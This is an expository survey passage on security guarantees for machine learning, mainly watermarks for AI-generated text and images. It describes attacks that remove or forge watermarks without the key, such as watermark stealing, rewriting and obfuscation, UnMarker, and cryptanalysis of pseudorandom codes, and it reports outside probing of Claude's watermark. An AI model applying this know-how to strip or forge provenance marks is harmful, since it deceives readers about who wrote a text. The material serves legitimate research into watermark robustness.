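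On 500 CIFAR-10 images, this more than doubled the certified radius for 18 percent of the images that kept their label, and increased one radius 81-fold. A milder version, which changed only some of the signs, more than doubled the radius for 5 percent. Neither version changed the classifier's accuracy enough to make an owner suspicious. Overstating the radius matters because adversarial examples become common just outside the true radius. Dahiya and colleagues cite tests by Cohen and colleagues, who found an adversarial example for 17 percent of ImageNet images within 1.5 times the certified radius, and for 53 percent within twice that radius.

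Cryptography is vulnerable in the same way, and attackers have exploited this. Dahiya and colleagues give the example of Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that the US National Security Agency promoted as a standard and that contained a secret weakness. Cryptography mainly needs random numbers to be unpredictable, but smoothing needs them to follow the right distribution. A cryptographically secure generator is therefore not enough for smoothing, because an attacker can tamper with the later step that shapes its output into a bell curve.

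NIST publishes 15 statistical tests for random number generators. Three of them caught every tampered generator when Dahiya and colleagues tested a million bits at a time. For the subtlest attacks, the tests were reliable only above about 100,000 bits, but NIST's recommended minimum for these three tests is 100 bits. Dahiya and colleagues want standards that require longer samples and test the finished noise. Running the full set of tests takes hours, so an owner can't do it for every image.

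This attack breaks an assumption of the theorem by corrupting the software around the model. An attacker with this much access could often replace the classifier itself, but tampering with the noise is harder to notice. Many companies also get their random numbers from a cloud provider or a software library that they don't inspect.

### Signatures and attackers with limited computing power

Certificates hold against attackers with unlimited computing power, which is a stronger guarantee than cryptographers usually require. A cipher with a key much shorter than the message can be broken by trying every key, but no real attacker has the computing power to do that. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, asked whether a classifier's security could also rely on attackers' limited computing power, so that adversarial examples might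 exist but be too hard to find.

They constructed such a classifier with digital signatures. A signer has two related keys, a private one for signing data and a public one that anyone can use to check a signature. Without the private key, no one can feasibly sign new data. Whoever produces an input creates a fresh pair of keys, signs the input, and attaches the signature and the public key. The classifier rejects the input if the signature is invalid. Otherwise, it passes the original data to an ordinary, vulnerable classifier.

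The attacker may change only a limited number of positions in the whole package, and has three options:

- Changing only the signature doesn't help, because the data and its correct label stay the same.
- Changing the data requires a new valid signature, which the attacker can't produce without the private key.
- Replacing the public key with one of the attacker's own would make signing easy. To prevent this, the construction stores the public key in an error-correcting code, which spreads it over so many positions that replacing it would exceed the limit.

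An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one was valid for the altered data. The signature is short, so replacing it stays within the limit on how much the attacker may change. Adversarial examples therefore exist, but a cryptographic reduction shows that anyone who could find them efficiently could also forge signatures.

Garg and colleagues also constructed a task in which the classifier must label every input. Efficient attackers almost never succeed at it, while attackers with unlimited computation reduce the classifier to guessing between two labels. Conversely, they proved that if a classifier resists efficient attackers noticeably better than unlimited ones, and efficient programs can generate its inputs, then certain problems must be hard to solve. Any defense of this kind therefore needs a hardness assumption, as encryption does.

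The construction requires control over how inputs are produced. A hospital could have its scanners sign every image, which would protect the images on their way to the classifier. But signing wouldn't stop an attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign before a car's camera takes and signs the picture. The protection also holds only within a certain distance, because an attacker who can replace the whole package can create new keys and sign any picture. The owner could prevent this by accepting only keys from known scanners, but that is ordinary authentication and would work with any classifier.

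Garg and colleagues present their result as the first evidence that computational hardness can help in principle. They leave open whether it can help with practical tasks such as image classification when the inputs carry no signatures. They suggest that researchers look for certificates that hold only against attackers with limited computing power. Such certificates might cover larger distances than current ones.

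## Watermarks that rest on a secret key

A digital signature protects data only while it stays attached to the data, so someone who pastes a chatbot's text into an email leaves any signature behind. A company can instead mark the text with a statistical watermark, which is a pattern in the model's choice of words that readers don't notice but that someone with a secret key can detect.

Google has used a text watermark, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini products since 2024, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). The European Union's AI Act now requires companies to mark generated text in a machine-readable form, and Anthropic and OpenAI announced their own text watermarks in August and October 2026. The basic methods are public and the keys are secret, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends.

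### Green and red tokens

A language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, add three steps before the draw:

1. Feed the secret key and the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function. Its outputs look random to anyone without the key, but the same input always gives the same output.
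2. Use the output to choose a fraction γ of the vocabulary, such as half. These tokens are "green" and the rest are "red".
3. Add a constant δ to the score of every green token.

If the next word is equally likely to be "rainy" or "windy" and only "windy" is green, setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of "windy" by e², about 7.4, and raises its probability from 50 to 88 percent. If the preceding words were different, "rainy" might be green instead. When a red word has a probability of 99.9 percent, the same δ lowers it only to 99.3 percent. Factual passages, where few words are plausible at each step, therefore carry little of the watermark.

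The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the test for a text of T tokens, of which s are green:

z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

With γ = 0.5, about 100 of the 200 tokens in an ordinary text will be green by chance. If 130 are green, z = (130 − 100)/√50, or about 4.2. If each token had an independent 50 percent chance of being green, this would happen about once in 75,000 texts. A tester who checked a million human-written texts would therefore expect about 13 false alarms. Short texts give weaker evidence, since z is only 2.1 for a 50-token text with the same share of green tokens.

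A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect but pushes the model toward words it would not otherwise have produced. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached an average z above 5 with 35 tokens at δ = 2, but this required the model to compare several possible continuations at once.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text can mark text without favoring any word on average. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) explains this with a model completing the sentence "My favorite tropical fruit is". The model gives mango a probability of 50 percent, lychee 30, papaya 15 and durian 5.

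The system draws many candidates from these probabilities, repeats allowed, and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each round, the key and the preceding tokens determine a random bit for each word. A candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0, and a coin flip settles ties. The last candidate left becomes the next word.

*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of one round. If a token has probability p and bit g, its new probability is

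p × (1 + g − r),

where r is the total probability of all tokens whose bit is 1. Suppose mango and durian get a 1, so r is 0.55. Mango's probability rises to 0.5 × 1.45, or 72.5 percent, and lychee's falls to 13.5 percent. If every bit were the other way round, mango would have 27.5 percent. The average of 72.5 and 27.5 is 50, mango's original probability. Every set of bits has an opposite that is equally likely, so each word keeps its original probability on average. The formula also saves work, because a tournament of 30 rounds would otherwise need about a billion candidates for every word.

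The simplest detection method is the mean score, which averages the bits of all the tokens in a text over all the rounds. Ordinary text should score 0.5. For a watermarked token, the expected score in one round is

(3 − C) / 4,

where C is the probability that two candidates drawn at random are the same token. For the four fruits, C is 0.365 and the expected score in the first round is 0.66. If only one word is possible, C is 1 and the expected score is 0.5, the same as for ordinary text.

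The surviving candidates become more alike after each round, so C rises and later rounds add little evidence. Omidi and colleagues proved that as designers add rounds, detection with the mean score first improves and then gets worse, because the last rounds add only random bits. In tests on 100-token texts from Gemma-7B, with a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector caught 4 percent of watermarked texts with one round, 88 percent with 28 rounds, and 1 percent with 100 rounds, which is no better than chance.

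Omidi and colleagues used this result to design a removal attack that doesn't require the key. They started with 1,000 watermarked outputs, all of which the mean score detected. After the attack, it detected between 0 and 5 percent of them, depending on the model.

*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a weighted mean score that gives later rounds less weight. Google's Bayesian score instead estimates how likely each pattern of bits is with and without a watermark. Omidi and colleagues proved that adding rounds never makes the Bayesian score worse, and they recommend using it, although they tested their attack only against the mean score. But the Bayesian detector learns from sample texts, so it has no threshold with a guaranteed false positive rate, which a teacher would want before accusing a student of cheating. *TextSeal* (2026) rejects the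 detector because it lacks that guarantee.

### What the pseudorandom function protects

A watermark key is easy to replace, which is the first condition for a good secret. The company can change the key without retraining the model. However, text the model has already produced still carries the old mark, so the detector must also test for every past key. If each test has a false positive rate of 1 percent, testing for ten keys raises the overall rate to almost 10 percent.

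The second condition is that using the system should not reveal the secret. A good pseudorandom function keeps anyone from working out the key, however much watermarked text they collect. But an attacker can forge the watermark without the key by learning roughly which words the watermark favors in which places.

The simplest green-list schemes use the same list everywhere, and *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) points out that this list is the secret key. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, half of them green, the key is nearly 50,000 bits long. An attacker can still learn much of it by counting tokens, because green tokens appear more often in watermarked text than in ordinary text. A very long key did not help the keyed image classifiers either when the attacker could make progress without finding it.

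Making the list depend on the preceding tokens spreads the pattern over many lists but doesn't remove it, because the same preceding tokens always produce the same green list. A cipher avoids this leak by mixing a fresh random value into each message, so encrypting the same message twice gives unrelated results. The sender can transmit that value with the message, but a watermark detector receives only the text and must work out every list from it.

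### Forging a watermark from its outputs

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, showed that an attacker can learn these patterns cheaply. Their program queries a watermarked model and estimates which words the watermark favors. They calculated that the queries would be a one-time cost of less than $50 at ChatGPT's prices. The program could then write new text that passed as watermarked. It succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against one of the stronger green-list schemes, which nobody had forged before.

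Someone could forge a watermark to make it look as if a company's model had written a threat or a false medical claim. Jovanović and colleagues found that the learned patterns also help remove watermarks, even in settings that earlier researchers had considered safe. Before this, researchers had thought that a watermark that was easy to forge would be hard to remove.

Later attacks needed less data. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) describes one that learns from 10,000 watermarked texts, a number its designers set below what earlier attacks required. They tested it on two open models they had watermarked themselves, so the result doesn't show that the attack can forge a commercial watermark.

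According to *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, learned forgeries contain flaws that someone with the key can detect. If the attacker never saw a particular sequence of words, the forging program has to choose the next word without knowing which words are green. A forged text therefore has fewer green tokens after rare sequences than after common ones, while a genuine text doesn't show this difference. An attacker who collects more text will have seen more sequences, though, so the test makes a good forgery harder but not impossible.

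### Looking for Claude's watermark without the key

An attacker may want to know whether a model has a watermark before trying to learn its pattern. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect Claude's watermark, a version of SynthID-Text with undisclosed settings. The test asks the model to write a number and then choose one of four fruits. If the watermark depends on the digits just before the choice, changing those digits should shift the model's preference in the same direction across many different sentences.

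In ten versions of an existing test, Desyatirikov never detected a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic had said the model had one. The same test did detect a known watermark in a small open model. Experiments on that model suggested a possible reason. SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the sequence of tokens just before it has already appeared in the text. If the software also counts tokens in the user's prompt, a test that asks the model to copy a number will find nothing, even though the watermark is active elsewhere.

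Desyatirikov then showed the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked it to write the number without the spaces, so that the unspaced number would not already be in the prompt. With Fable, the probability of the preferred fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But an unmarked open model varied by 59 points on a similar test. Fable also refused 44 percent of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others. Under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, this made the result inconclusive.

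Anthropic later added watermarks to the two comparison models. One of them then showed a shift as large as Fable's, with no refusals, which makes a watermark the most likely explanation. An outsider can therefore probably detect Claude's watermark, but only with thousands of queries and careful controls. This difficulty is a weaker guarantee than the undetectability that cryptographers have proved for some other schemes.

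### What a detector gives an attacker

The watermarks described here use the same key for embedding and detection, unlike public-key signature schemes, in which anyone can check a signature without being able to make one. If a company published its detection program with the key inside, anyone could create perfect forgeries, so the company has to run the detector as a service.

Access to the detector also helps an attacker. If it returns a score, a forger can change a few words at a time and keep only the changes that raise the score, as Square Attack does with an image classifier. Someone removing a watermark can keep the changes that lower it. A detector that returns only "yes" or "no" reveals less, but attackers can still use it to check whether they have succeeded, which they would otherwise have to guess.

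Anthropic and OpenAI are limiting access to their text detectors. Anthropic first promised a public detection service, but its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now describes a private preview for eligible organizations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, along with some businesses that need to check their own output. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says access to its detector will also start with researchers. The EU's code of practice generally requires free detection tools, but the law firm PLMJ reports that it restricts less reliable ones, including watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists.

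These restrictions leave out most of the people who receive a suspicious text. Even those with access may infer too much from a positive result. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If a novelist has Claude translate a chapter, the translation carries the mark because Claude chose every word of it.

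### Why rewriting doesn't require the key

An attacker who only wants to remove a watermark does not need the key, because the detector can find the pattern only where the original tokens are still adjacent. Suppose a green list depends on the four preceding tokens, and someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random. A token is sure to keep its original color only if it and the four before it are all unchanged, which has a probability of 0.75^5, or about 24 percent. In the example with 130 green tokens out of 200, the expected number of green tokens drops to about 107, and z drops from 4.2 to 1.0.

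Making the list depend on fewer tokens would help the watermark survive editing, but the same sequences would come up more often, and an attacker could learn the lists from less text.

Measurements of a deployed watermark show a similar drop. OpenAI's textGrain method limits how strongly the watermark affects the model's random choices, which reduces repetitive writing but makes detection harder (*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, 2026). *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector catches about 80 percent of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1 percent, but 17 percent after someone changes a quarter of the words.

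Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, but replies that such a text is arguably no longer AI-generated. This is reasonable if a person does the rewriting, but less convincing if a program does. *Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this for computer code. Programmers have long used obfuscators, which make code hard to read without changing what it does. The researchers ran watermarked code from two models through four obfuscators and tested three watermarks, including SynthID-Text. They measured how often a detector scores a watermarked program higher than an unmarked one, where random guessing would give 50 percent. After obfuscation, the figure was close to 50 percent for every detector and never above 60.

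They also proved that if a watermark depends on short runs of tokens, then after enough rewriting a detector flags watermarked code no more often than ordinary code. The proof assumes that the rewriting rules are unrelated to the watermark's pattern, which was true in 96 percent of the 1,620 cases they tested. An ordinary obfuscator meets this condition because whoever wrote it knew nothing about the key.

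### SynthID for images

Google also uses the name SynthID for an image watermark, which changes pixels in a way that people can't see. Detection is much more open for images than for text. Since November 2025, anyone has been able to check a picture for Google's mark in the Gemini app (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*).

OpenAI adopted SynthID for its own images in May 2026 and for audio in July. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also introduced a public tool that checks whether a picture came from OpenAI. If the tool finds no mark, the result is inconclusive, because someone may have removed the mark.

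Google's SynthID watermark works well when nobody tries to remove it. In July 2026 it exposed a hoax image of US senator Mitch McConnell, even after people had shared screenshots of the image on several platforms (The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*).

It is less clear how well SynthID resists deliberate attacks. In April 2026 a software developer announced that he had reverse-engineered it and could strip the mark from generated images or insert it into other pictures. Google denied this. In the Verge article *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, Weatherbed judged the claim "Kind of, but not really". Insertion would be the more serious problem, because a real news photograph with a forged mark would look AI-generated to anyone who checked it.

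There is better evidence for removal. Researchers at the University of Waterloo built a tool called UnMarker that removes watermarks without the key, the detector, or any information about which watermark an image has. They reasoned that every image watermark must be invisible and survive cropping and resizing, and that these requirements leave designers few places to hide it. A secret key doesn't give them more. The university's announcement, *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, reports that UnMarker removed the watermark more than 50 percent of the time in tests on several systems, including SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature. It also states that the tool can remove any watermark, which is a stronger claim than this figure supports.

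A 50 percent success rate would still be enough for many attackers, because someone who needs one convincing fake can make several, check each with the public detector and publish one that passes.

### Signed metadata

Companies also attach a signed statement to the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the standard format. When a program creates an image, it writes a short statement of where the image came from, adds a hash of the image, and signs both with a private key. If someone changes a pixel or copies the statement onto another image, the hash no longer matches.

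This is ordinary cryptography, and the security proofs for signatures apply to it. To forge a note, an attacker would have to steal the private key or break the signature scheme, and collecting a million signed images would not help. The company can therefore let everyone check files. Anthropic offers a free public checker for its signed files, while access to its text detector is limited.

But the signature protects the note only from changes. Anyone can delete the note, and people often do so by accident. OpenAI says a note can get lost or stop working when a picture is uploaded, downloaded, converted to another format, resized or captured in a screenshot. The picture then looks like any other unsigned picture. OpenAI therefore uses both signed notes and watermarks, since a signed note can carry more information and a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

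The signature also proves only who signed the note, not that the note gives a full account of the picture. Camera makers use the same standard, so someone could photograph an AI-generated image on a screen with such a camera and get a valid signature on the photo. A missing note is not evidence of anything while most legitimate files also lack one.

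## Watermarks with cryptographic security proofs

Digital signatures with security proofs can protect a note attached to a file against forgery, but anyone can delete the note. Cryptographers have also designed watermarks that are embedded in the words or pixels and have their own security proofs. Each proof is based on a security game, like the one for encryption, so what it guarantees depends on what the attacker can do in the game and on the proof's hardness assumption.

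### Four properties and their games

Researchers ask for up to four properties, and each has its own game:

| Property | What the attacker has | How the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Nothing that depends on the key | Writes a text that the detector flags |
| Undetectability | Answers to any prompts they choose | Tells the watermarked model from the original |
| Robustness | Watermarked answers and, in stronger versions, the detector | Edits an answer, within a stated limit, so that the detector misses it |
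| Unforgeability | Watermarked answers and the detector | Writes a text far from every answer that the detector still flags |

*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) uses an undetectability game. The attacker can query the original model and a second model, which is either another copy of the original or the watermarked version. The attacker may choose each prompt after seeing the earlier answers, and has to say which the second model is. The designer has to prove that no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance.

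This test is demanding because it also covers quality. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, notes that if the watermark made answers worse by any measure a program can compute efficiently, an attacker could use that measure to win the game. Green-list watermarks fail the test because they change the probabilities of words, and *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) lists them among the detectable schemes. A scheme can also pass when the attacker sees only one answer but fail when the attacker sees many. If a company used the same secret random numbers for every answer, each answer would look ordinary, but the same opening words would keep coming up.

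The usual definition of soundness is much weaker. It covers only text written independently of the key, which Song and Shahabi consider too narrow now that almost everyone reads text from chatbots. Many robustness proofs have a similar gap, since they cover only edits by someone who has never seen other watermarked text.

### Replacing the model's random choices

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines undetectability and gives the first scheme that achieves it. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Almost all of cryptography needs at least this assumption.

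Such schemes work because a language model draws each token at random, and the company can choose where the randomness comes from. Suppose the only tokens are 0 and 1, and the model gives 1 a probability of 30 percent. The program takes a bit x. If x is 1, it writes 1 60 percent of the time, and if x is 0, it always writes 0. When x is a fair coin flip, 1 still comes up 30 percent of the time, so the watermark doesn't change the text's distribution. But the token agrees with x 80 percent of the time, and a detector with the values of x can look for this agreement.

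If the bits come from a pseudorandom function with a secret key, nobody without the key can tell them from truly random bits. Anyone who could tell watermarked text from ordinary text could therefore break the pseudorandom function.

The detector has to work out the bits from the text alone. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) describes a simplified version of how earlier schemes do this. The program starts with ℓ random bits and computes each later bit from the ℓ bits before it. The detector repeats the calculation and checks whether far more than half of the bits match.

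The number ℓ has to be large, because after about 2^(ℓ/2) answers the same ℓ bits will come up twice and reveal a pattern. But a large ℓ makes the watermark fragile, as with green lists that depend on many preceding tokens. With ℓ = 100 and 5 percent of the bits changed, only about 0.6 percent of the checks have all their bits intact. The 2023 scheme has the same weakness, because it works only if long stretches of text survive unchanged.

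### Pseudorandom codes

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it from a damaged copy. Redundancy would help a watermark survive editing, but it also creates a pattern, which an undetectable watermark must hide. Christ and Gunn solve this with a pseudorandom code, whose pattern only the holder of a secret key can detect.

The secret key is a long list of parity checks. Each check covers a few positions, such as 5, 90 and 212, and passes if the bits there contain an even number of 1s. To watermark each answer, the program picks a new random string that passes every check, flips each bit with a small probability, and uses the result, called a codeword, in place of the coin flips. The detector counts how many checks fail.

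Suppose that each check covers three bits and the noise flips 10 percent of them. A check passes if the noise flipped none of its bits or exactly two, which has a probability of

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.729 + 0.027 = 0.756.

About 24 percent of the checks therefore fail, compared with 50 percent for unrelated text. With 10,000 checks, Christ and Gunn's rule flags a text if fewer than 4,000 fail. If an editor flips another 10 percent of the bits at random, 18 percent end up wrong, because some of the editor's flips undo the noise. About 37 percent of the checks then fail, so the rule still detects the watermark.

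The program adds noise to hide the checks. Without the noise, anyone who collected enough codewords could find the pattern by solving linear equations. The noise means an attacker must instead solve a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN). In this problem, someone hides a string of bits and repeatedly reveals whether a random selection of them adds up to an odd or even number, but a fixed share of these answers are wrong. Nobody knows an efficient way to recover the hidden string, or even to tell the answers from coin flips.

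Longer checks are harder for an attacker to find, but noise spoils more of them. If every check covered three bits however long the codeword was, an attacker could try every set of three positions. With 14 bits per check and 10 percent noise, about 48 of 100 checks fail, which is hard to tell from the 50 expected by chance. Christ and Gunn therefore let the number of bits per check grow slowly, in proportion to log n for a codeword of n bits.

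The resulting watermark is provably undetectable and, in long and varied enough text, provably survives random changes to any fixed share of the bits below one half. With an extra assumption about the text, it also survives random deletions. The proof assumes either that learning parity with noise (LPN) is very hard, or that LPN is somewhat hard and nobody can efficiently spot a short check planted in otherwise random data (the planted XOR problem).

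The same codes work for images. A generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from a grid of random numbers, positive and negative, and gradually turns it into a picture. In a scheme by Gunn, Zhao and Song, the codeword sets the signs of these numbers, and the detector approximately reverses the process to recover the signs.

*Reject and Report* (2026) illustrates this kind of argument with a proof for another image watermark. The proof starts from the real security game and replaces the secret parts of the scheme one at a time, first the codewords with truly random bits, then the output of a pseudorandom generator with truly random values. An attacker who could detect either replacement could break that part of the scheme. After both replacements, a one-time pad hides what remains, so the attacker can learn nothing from it.

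### Attacks on codes of practical size

Christ and Gunn's proof is asymptotic, and they did not say how long a codeword should be in practice. In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how much computation attacks would take at realistic codeword lengths of up to 2^17 bits, enough for 4,096 tokens at 32 bits each. They assumed that the attacker has the key for embedding watermarks, which Christ and Gunn's design allows a company to publish.

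The embedding key is a table with one row of bits for each position in the codeword. If a secret check covers three positions, their rows cancel when added together. An attacker can find such checks by adding pairs of rows from one half of the table and looking for single rows in the other half that cancel them. For three-bit checks, this takes about 2^22 steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. After finding a few checks, the attacker can detect the watermark.

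Another attack exploits a flaw in the key-generation program, which often gives two positions identical rows. The bits at those positions always match before noise is added, and with 10 percent noise they match 82 percent of the time, rather than the 50 percent expected by chance. For checks of three or four bits, nearly every key for the text scheme had this flaw. Wang and colleagues propose a fix.

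A third attack removes the watermark. The attacker guesses a small set of positions that the noise left alone, solves linear equations for the rest of the codeword, and tries again if the result doesn't fit. The recovered codeword shows which bits are noisy, so the attacker flips only the others. If the noise is 10 percent and the attacker flips another 10 percent of the bits, 20 percent are wrong, compared with about 18 percent with random flips. That difference can be enough to defeat a detector that tolerates 18 percent.

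The table gives the results for text, in bits of security. The text scheme leaves some settings unspecified, so Wang and colleagues took the formula for the claimed security level from the image scheme.

| Bits in each check | Claimed security | Cheapest detection attack | Removal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 21 | 72 |
| 7 | 107 | 43 | 74 |
| 10 | 148 | 66 | 74 |
| 14 | 202 | 94 | 73 |

Repairing the key generator would raise the detection figures in the last three rows to 52, 73 and 100. The removal attack hardly depends on the length of the checks, and it limits codewords of up to 2^17 bits to less than 75 bits of security. Reaching 128 bits would require codewords of more than 2^24 bits, or over 524,288 tokens. That is 16 times the longest output of the models that Wang and colleagues considered and as long as several novels, so a teacher couldn't use such a watermark to check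 an essay.

These attacks don't contradict the proof, which rules out success by any polynomial-time attacker as the codeword grows, provided the checks grow too. Trying every set of log n positions in an n-bit codeword takes roughly n^(log n) steps. That grows faster than any polynomial, but a codeword that fits in one answer can be short enough for an attacker to complete the search. The image scheme has codewords of 2^14 bits. Its designers suggested seven-bit checks for undetectability, and finding those takes about 2^45 steps. They mostly used three-bit checks, to which the proof doesn't apply.

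Keeping the embedding key secret would help only a little. Christ, Golowich and colleagues note in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) that an attacker could test every set of three positions against a collection of watermarked images. For 2^14 positions, there are about 730 billion (2^39) such sets.

If the owner wanted the watermark to be undetectable in order to preserve quality, a difference that takes millions of targeted calculations to find won't bother any reader. But an attacker who finds the hidden pattern can use it to remove the watermark. In tests on 100 images with three-bit checks, Wang and colleagues removed the watermark from 67 percent by changing each color value by at most 8 of its 255 steps, and from 96 percent by changing it by at most 16.

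### Codes for ordinary text

A more basic problem with the text scheme is that ordinary writing is too predictable for it. In the example where the model gave 1 a probability of 30 percent, the token matched the hidden bit 80 percent of the time. If that probability is only 1 percent, the match rate falls to 51 percent, and the token gives the detector almost no information.

Wang and colleagues tested the scheme on a DeepSeek model with seven billion weights. They varied the temperature, which sets how random the model's choices are. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, the owner's detector could not find the watermark. At 1.4 it found the watermark in 60 percent of the outputs, but the text kept switching between languages, and at higher temperatures the text was nearly unreadable.

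Entropy measures unpredictability, and a fair coin flip has one bit of it. According to Christ and colleagues, realistic text has only about one bit per word. Earlier robust schemes needed an amount of entropy that grows with the vocabulary size or the security parameter, unless they made strong assumptions about the text. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) constructs an undetectable watermark that needs one bit of entropy in a fixed share of the tokens, however large the vocabulary. If the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem is hard enough, the watermark survives random replacement of almost half the tokens.

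This guarantee covers only random replacements. Mazor and colleagues explain why no scheme can survive deliberate changes to half of the tokens when each token has just one bit of entropy. Suppose a model writes a series of tokens, each "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. An editor can turn this text into any of at least half of all possible series by changing at most half of the tokens. A detector that still recognized the watermark after every such change would flag at least half of all random series, which would make it useless.

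Their extension to deletions depends on a further assumption about prompts. The assumption rules out a known trick in which a user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis, which removes a large part of the text in a regular pattern.

Christ and colleagues handled deliberate edits with a new pseudorandom code. All earlier pseudorandom codes hid a small pattern that an attacker could search for. The new code starts from a Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code with a fast decoder. The owner secretly shuffles the positions and relabels the symbols at each position, then adds noise. The detector undoes the shuffling and relabeling and runs the ordinary decoder.

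The proof assumes that the disguised codewords look random, which Christ and colleagues call the permuted codes conjecture. They showed that it follows from an earlier conjecture about "permuted puzzles", which cryptographers had used to look up database entries privately. All three disguises are necessary, because Christ and colleagues found or cited an attack on every version that omits one.

The resulting watermark survives a fixed share of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if the attacker has the detection key and unlimited computing power. A company could therefore publish its detector without making the watermark less robust. But the guaranteed share of edits is very small. It is roughly proportional to the seventh power of the entropy per token, so halving that entropy reduces the share by a factor of about 128.

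Christ and colleagues did not know how to make the embedding key public in their design. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) has since presented edit-tolerant codes with a public embedding key, including binary codes.

### Forgeries that count as forgeries

Publishing a detector is also risky if its key lets people forge the watermark. Digital signatures would prevent such forgery. Christ and Gunn had already hidden signatures in text, but a signature could be checked only if the signed passage was unchanged.

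The conflict between signatures and robustness comes from the definition of forgery. For an ordinary signature, a forgery is any message that passes the check but that the signer never signed. A robust watermark has to accept a text after someone corrects two typos, even though the model never wrote that exact text. The ordinary definition would therefore count every edited text that still passes detection as a forgery.

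*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) changed the definition of unforgeability. In its security game, the attacker may query the model and has the public key for checking watermarks, but wins only by producing text that is flagged as watermarked and is far from every answer the model gave. Text close to one of those answers should still be flagged.

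The scheme builds such signatures with property-preserving hashes, which reveal whether two inputs are close but little else. Unlike NeuralHash, these hashes have an exact definition of closeness and a proof that no efficient attacker can find inputs for which the comparison gives the wrong result. A signer can sign the hash of a text instead of the text itself, and a checker then compares the signed hash with the hash of the suspicious text. If the limit is 50 changed bits, the checker accepts a text that differs from the original in 30 bits but rejects one that differs in 400. To make a watermark, the scheme hides these signatures in the model's output with a method that also tolerates edits.

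The construction works with any standard signature scheme, and its watermark is undetectable, robust and unforgeable. But it measures distance only by substitutions, so deleting one word near the start can shift the rest of the text and make it look different.

A small edit can also change the meaning. If a chatbot writes "take two tablets" and someone changes "two" to "ten", the text is still close to the original and passes the check. Lin and colleagues doubt that any single measure of closeness could settle who is responsible for an edited text, so they add recoverability, meaning the detector returns the passage the model originally wrote. A reader can then see that the model recommended two tablets.

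### Why unlimited rewriting removes any watermark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that a strong watermark is impossible, meaning one that nobody can remove without making the output noticeably worse. Their theorem makes two assumptions about the attacker:

- The attacker can judge how well a text answers the prompt, at least up to the quality of the watermarked model's own answers.
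- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from one good answer to practically any other.

The attacker starts with the watermarked answer, makes a small change, keeps the change if the quality hasn't dropped, and repeats. After enough steps, the result is close to a random choice from all good answers. A detector with few false alarms can flag only a small share of good answers, so the final text almost certainly isn't flagged. The attacker doesn't need the key or need to know which watermark the company uses.

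The final text doesn't have to mean the same as the original; a student, for example, only needs an essay that would get the same grade. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on text from Llama 2, using a small model to replace short passages and a larger one to judge quality. For the green-list watermark, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, below the usual threshold for detection. GPT-4 compared the texts from before and after the attack and preferred the originals only slightly, with an average score of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

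The second assumption is harder to satisfy. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) restates it as a requirement that the attacker be able to get from any good answer to any other without passing through a worse one. A sonnet may not allow this, since changing one rhyming word spoils the poem until the word it rhymes with changes too. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. They also note that an answer with only one correct form can't carry a watermark.

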